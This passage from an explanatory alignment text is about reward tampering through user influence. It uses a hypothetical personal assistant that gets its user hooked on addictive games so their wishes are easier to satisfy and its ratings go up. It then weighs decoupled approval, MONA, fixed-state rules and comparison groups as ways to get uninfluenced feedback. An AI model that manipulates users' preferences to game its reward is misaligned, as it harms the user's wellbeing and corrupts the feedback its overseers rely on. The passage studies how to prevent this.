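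Uninfluenced feedback is hardest to collect when the same person works with the agent for months, because a stranger, whom the agent has not influenced, does not know what that person wants. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant meant to be useful to its user. If it gets the user to depend on addictive games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and its ratings go up.

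Decoupled approval and MONA remove the reward for changing the user, but they don't restore the user's earlier judgement. Suppose that at first this user would give 3 points to an evening of games and 6 to help with a job application. After a month of games, they would give 8 and 6. Both methods would steer the assistant away from games at the start, when games scored lower. If the habit forms anyway, perhaps through a few random choices in training or a friend's suggestion, both methods train on the new scores and the assistant starts to encourage the habit.

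The trainer could keep using the scores from the first month. This is the fixed-state rule, and it would also ignore good changes, such as a new interest in chess. A simulation of how the user would have developed with a default assistant could account for these changes, but it would have to predict how one person would change over months. The digital twins described earlier were poor at predicting individuals even on a single questionnaire.

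A developer can collect uninfluenced feedback from a comparison group instead of simulating it. The developer gives a random sample of users the default assistant while other users have the trained one, then asks the sample to score the trained assistant's work. Their scores show how uninfluenced users judge the work on average, which may be enough for an assistant that serves a large public. The developer still doesn't learn what a particular user of the trained assistant would have come to want with the default one. Comparing the two groups' scores for the same work also measures how much the trained assistant has changed its users' judgement.
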